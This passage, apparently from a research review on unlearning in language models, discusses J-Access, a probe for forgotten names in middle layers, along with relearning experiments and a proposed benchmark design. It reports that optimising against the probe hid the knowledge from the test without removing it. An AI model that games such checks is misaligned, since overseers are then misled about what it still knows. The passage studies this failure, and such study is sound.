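In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for forgotten names in a model's middle layers. They use a linear approximation of the remaining layers to translate the activations into words, then check whether the forgotten name is among the ten strongest candidates. Their score, J-Access, covers only questions that the model no longer answers with that name. It is scaled so that 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original.

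Across 398 public models that had undergone unlearning on TOFU, the median score was 0.00 for NPO and 0.88 for RMU. This matches the difference in recovery that neither distance nor FRAG could explain, although the two studies used different models. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. J-Access predicted how quickly and completely a model recovered, but not which facts would return.

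Training models to minimise J-Access directly lowered the score, but the models recovered more of the unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning. The training had hidden the knowledge from the test. Weight-space distance has the same weakness when used as a training target, because a method can increase it without removing any knowledge.

The same public models could be used to compare all the predictors. For a model of about 1.2 billion weights, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues needed 25 seconds to calculate FRAG and about 30 minutes for their shortest relearning run, so one such run on each of 398 models would take about 200 hours. The comparison should record steps to a fixed threshold, include only models that still work, test each predictor on unlearning methods not used to fit it, and use the same optimiser throughout. In one test by the same group, an RMU model's extraction strength stayed at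 0.035 after an epoch of plain gradient descent but reached 0.597 with the Adagrad optimiser at the same learning rate.

Each model would need separate fine-tuning runs on retain data and on the forget set, because the proposed mechanisms imply different results for the two. The location of the weight changes should matter most with retain data, which may provide no gradient for the edited weights. The answer margin and the flatness of the forget loss should matter more when the model is trained directly on the forgotten answers.
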